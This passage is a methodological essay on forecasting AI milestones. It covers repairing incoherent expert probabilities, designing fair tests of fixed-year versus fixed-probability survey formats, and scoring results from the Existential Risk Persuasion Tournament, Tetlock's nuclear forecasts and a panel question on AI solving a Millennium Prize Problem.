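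Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of these correlations. To check this, Paleka and colleagues compared forecasting accuracy with the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Consistency over all ten rules therefore predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting.

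Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. For each question, they generated related ones, repaired the whole set of answers, and kept the repaired answer to the original question. The repaired forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but not reliably on other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem on coherence and scoring, because the theorem covers the total score for a set of answers and they kept only one answer from each set.

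### What a repair can hide

A repair makes the smallest change that removes a contradiction, but the result may be very different from what the expert meant. Some respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues probably divided their probability among separate periods. Someone who does this might write 50%, 30% and 20% for horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years when their cumulative probabilities are 50%, 80% and 100%. A least-squares repair, which requires only that the numbers not fall, changes all three to 33%. The repaired answers are coherent, but they look like the view of someone who thinks the event will happen either within ten years or not within forty. The original answers would have shown the elicitor that the question was confusing.

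A repair can also add beliefs that nobody expressed. In the example of Alice, Bob and Chris, the repaired probabilities are 15% for q and 15% for p and q together, which leaves 0% for q without p. If p is human-level AI and q is mass unemployment, the panel now appears certain that mass unemployment can't happen without human-level AI, though none of the three judges said so. An official who relied on the repaired numbers would have no reason to prepare for mass unemployment from any other cause.

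Contradictions can also reveal real uncertainty. Suppose an expert gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance when asked directly but 12% when the question is broken into a chain of steps, and can't decide which is right after seeing both. Repairing the answers might produce 7%, a figure the expert never gave, and hide the sixfold difference between formats. Publishing the original answers beside the repaired ones, with the number of experts who revised their answers, lets readers see that difference and apply another repair if they disagree with the analyst's.

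## Testing which format forecasts better

An elicitor can check and repair answers straight away, but needs to know the outcomes to find out which format forecasts better. A fair test of whether fixed-year or fixed-probability questions give more accurate dates for AI milestones has to use the same respondents, definitions and survey dates for both formats. Two published surveys, one in each format, would probably differ in all three.

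### What a fair test needs

The institute should assign experts to the formats at random. If experts chose their own format, optimists might mostly pick the one that asks for a year. Both groups need the same definition of the event, the same background material and about the same amount of time. Time matters because a chain of six steps makes people think for longer than a direct estimate does, and the extra thought might improve forecasts in any format.

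Some of the events have to resolve within a few years. The institute also has to score both groups on one scale, even though one group gives probabilities and the other gives years. It can turn each expert's answers into a cumulative probability curve and compare the curve with what happened, month by month, counting 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The expert's score is the average squared difference. The score depends partly on how the analyst draws the curve between the answers, so the institute should choose a method before it knows any outcomes.

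The institute should measure consistency separately, since a single direct estimate can't be inconsistent on its own. After the main questions, everyone should answer the same few linked questions, such as ones asking for a conditional probability and a joint probability. The institute can then compare how often each group's answers violate the product rule.

With a few hundred experts per format, one question can show that two formats produce different answers, but not which answers are better, because each event has only one outcome no matter how many experts forecast it. Suppose every event in a test has a true probability of 50%, and one format always gives 50% while the other is always off by e. The first format's squared error is lower by e² per question on average, but chance typically moves the difference on each question by e in either direction. The first format therefore needs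 about 2.7/e² independent questions to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead.

| Error of the worse format | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | About 1,100 |
| 10 percentage points | About 270 |
| 20 percentage points | About 70 |

### The same people or different people

In a between-person design, each expert sees only one format, so memory can't hide a format effect, but individual contradictions can't show up either.

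In a within-person design, each expert answers in both formats, so researchers can see where an expert's two answers contradict each other. This design also needs far fewer people. Suppose experts' probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, but the change from one format to the other has a standard deviation of 10. To measure the average change with a standard error of 2.5 points, a between-person design needs 200 experts in each group, while a within-person design needs 16 in total.

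The drawback of asking the same experts in both formats is that they remember their first answers. An expert who has just named 2045 as the even-chance year will probably say about 50% when asked for the probability by 2045, even if they would otherwise have given a different number. To reduce this problem, half the experts can start with each format and answer in the other a few weeks later. Comparing the two groups' first answers then provides a between-person test. If the groups differ by 20 percentage points, but each person's own two answers differ by only 5, memory is probably hiding most of the format effect.

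Researchers can also have each expert use both formats, each for a different milestone. Half the experts give probabilities for one milestone and years for another, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody answers the same question twice, but the researchers can still adjust for each person's general optimism.

### How close existing studies come

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues asked randomly assigned groups about the same event using different timing formats, but nobody can say which format was more accurate until the event happens or the dates pass. The survey's narrower milestones will have outcomes sooner. Scoring only the milestones that have already happened would tend to favor the people who named years, because they gave earlier dates, so a fair score also has to include the milestones that haven't happened.

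Other experiments have different limitations as tests of which format forecasts better. Mellers's question about Assad went to randomly assigned groups and had a known outcome, but a single outcome is too little evidence to compare the formats' accuracy. The comparison of percentages with odds asked about extinction by 2100, so nobody can score those forecasts for decades. Jain and colleagues came closer to a suitable test by adding intermediate dates for some forecasters and scoring the results, but they studied quantities such as share prices over short periods.

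The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could run a much better test of formats, using questions about AI. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that they had tested the default values in the panel's interactive forms and the order of options within questions. They promised the results in a later report and planned further experiments on the wording and order of questions. Defaults could matter because an expert may not move a slider far from where it starts. These first tests vary presentation and don't compare, say, a direct estimate with a chain of steps. But the panel has hundreds of paid experts and many questions with early deadlines, so it could assign formats at random and score the forecasts as the questions resolve.

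### The tournament's early results

Some outcomes are now known for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but they allow a comparison only between groups of people, not between formats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a 2025 review of 38 questions. Four were about AI, and both groups had expected slower progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

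| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

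A format that makes people name earlier dates would have had the same mixed record. A test that used only AI questions from these years would make that format look better than it is, so a fair test needs to include technologies that arrived later than expected as well as earlier.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, whereas the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. A test of formats should score group medians as well as individual forecasts, because a format could make each expert's answer noisier and still produce an equally accurate median.

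The correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because accuracy varied little between groups and luck has a large effect over 38 questions. But the scores so far give officials little reason to prefer the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' much lower one, or the reverse. The next questions resolve in 2030.

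Murphy and colleagues found a similar pattern among 832 members of the public, whom they split in half by accuracy on 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away. On 68 forecasts about AI, the more accurate half expected less progress than the less accurate half in 28% of forecasts and more in 22%. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the remaining 50%.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

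A few forecasts are old enough to score over a much longer period. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better).

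| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always answering 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always answering 0% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, but they were still informative at 25 years. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast as on the nuclear questions.

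The evidence on nuclear weapons is limited, despite the number of forecasts. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and only 15 specialists took part across the two years. The 126 cases in the main comparison with other forecasters come from 42 questions, each asked at three horizons. These cases aren't independent, because a test explosion within five years also settles the 10- and 25-year questions.

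Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. But they made the task harder than necessary by giving people only about a minute per country and allowing answers only in steps of 10 percentage points. Sixty-five percent of all answers were zero.

All forecasters used the same multi-horizon format, so the study shows that this format can work over 25 years but not that it works better than another. For future studies, Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking for the probability that the event ever happens and then, assuming it does, for the years by which it is 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have happened. This format, which the study didn't test, would let forecasters give very small probabilities.

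The nuclear specialists' answers also came closest to what a constant risk, compounded correctly, would give. But better compounding doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance within five years, and 60% within both 10 and 25 years. A constant risk would imply 75% and 97%. If the event doesn't happen within 25 years, the forecaster's squared error for that period is 0.36, while the compounded answer's is 0.94. A format that corrects only the neglect of time can therefore make a forecast worse when the starting probability is too high.

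### A prize problem solved early

In 2025 the panel answered a multi-horizon question about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Events have already made the question outdated. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Only one had been solved when the experts answered.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
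|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof came more than a year before the panel's first deadline. Assuming a constant risk until the end of 2027, the median expert's forecast implied a probability of about 5% for a solution this early.

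The question may take longer to resolve formally. It requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute either that AI found a solution or that the people who found it testify to substantial help from AI. That help counts only if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges a formally verified proof but doesn't assess Claude's share of the work. It also defends the "unhurried" process for awarding the prizes.

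Many experts who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. But the question was about a solution, not a prize, so some of the low answers may reflect a reading of the rules rather than a view of AI. Stating in the question that the date of the proof counts, even if the reports come later, could have prevented this.

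The median answers were coherent: they rose over time and implied a yearly chance of 4% to 5% until 2030 and about 7% after that, which is reasonable for a technology that keeps improving. But they put its arrival far too late. If the question resolves as "yes" for all three dates, the squared errors are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, averaging 0.54. Answering 50% each time would score 0.25. Answers of 60%, 50% and 70% would score better still, at 0.17, even though they are incoherent because the probability falls between the first and second dates.

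None of this shows that the multi-horizon design is a poor format. A tenth of the experts using it gave at least 44.5% for 2027. The three dates also count as only one test, because one proof settles them all. If another format had produced 20% for 2027, the outcome would favour it over the panel's 10% by only two to one. Any format that raises probabilities would have had the same advantage, whether or not it helped people think.

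Forecasts given as dates also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. A straight line between the panel's medians reaches 50% in mid-2038. We can't attribute the earlier 2031 answer to the date format, because that question also counted solutions found without AI, and different people answered it. Small changes in how the event is defined can matter more than the format. A stricter Metaculus question, which required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, had a median of June 2035.

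The panelists' written reasons suggest that beliefs about AI caused much of the error. Several panelists with low forecasts thought that current models lacked the creativity for such problems or that researchers would first have to invent a new kind of AI. Someone who believed either would probably have given a late date or a low probability in any format.

### From short horizons to long ones

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, so a test of formats has to use nearer dates and assume that the results carry over. This assumption is reasonable for errors caused by misunderstanding the question. If showing several years side by side stops people from giving a lower probability that something happens by 2030 than by 2027, it will probably prevent the same error for 2050 and 2100.

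Accuracy is less likely to carry over. In the nuclear forecasts, always answering 0% did as well as the specialists at five years, but its error was more than twice theirs at 25. A format that encourages people to expect no change could therefore do well in a five-year test and badly over a longer period. The tournament's short-range questions also favoured such answers. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of the simple rules partly to rare events not happening and trends continuing.

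Even a good forecasting record over 25 years may not help with forecasts for the next 75. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one did so in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better scores so far. But the two groups gave nearly the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group has done better hardly changes the estimate for 2097. A nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists slightly worse scores than the others.

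Tetlock and colleagues tried to extend the results by fitting curves to the growth in error. On these curves, nuclear specialists still beat a constant answer of 50% after 100 years, while forecasts about borders become no better than that answer soon after 50 years. Always answering 50% is a low standard for rare events, since always answering 0% also beat it at 25 years on both subjects. The curves also assume that error keeps growing in the same way, which is doubtful for AI. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is unstable.

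Comparing the formats at several horizons would be a better way to study the transfer. The institute could randomly assign experts to fixed-year or fixed-probability questions about the same milestones, then score their curves after one, three, five and ten years. If one format leads by a similar margin each time, it probably has some advantage at fifteen years too. If its lead halves at each step, the one-year result is a poor guide to 2050. The panel already asks about 2027, 2030 and 2040, so it could start by giving half its experts the next such question in the fixed-probability format.
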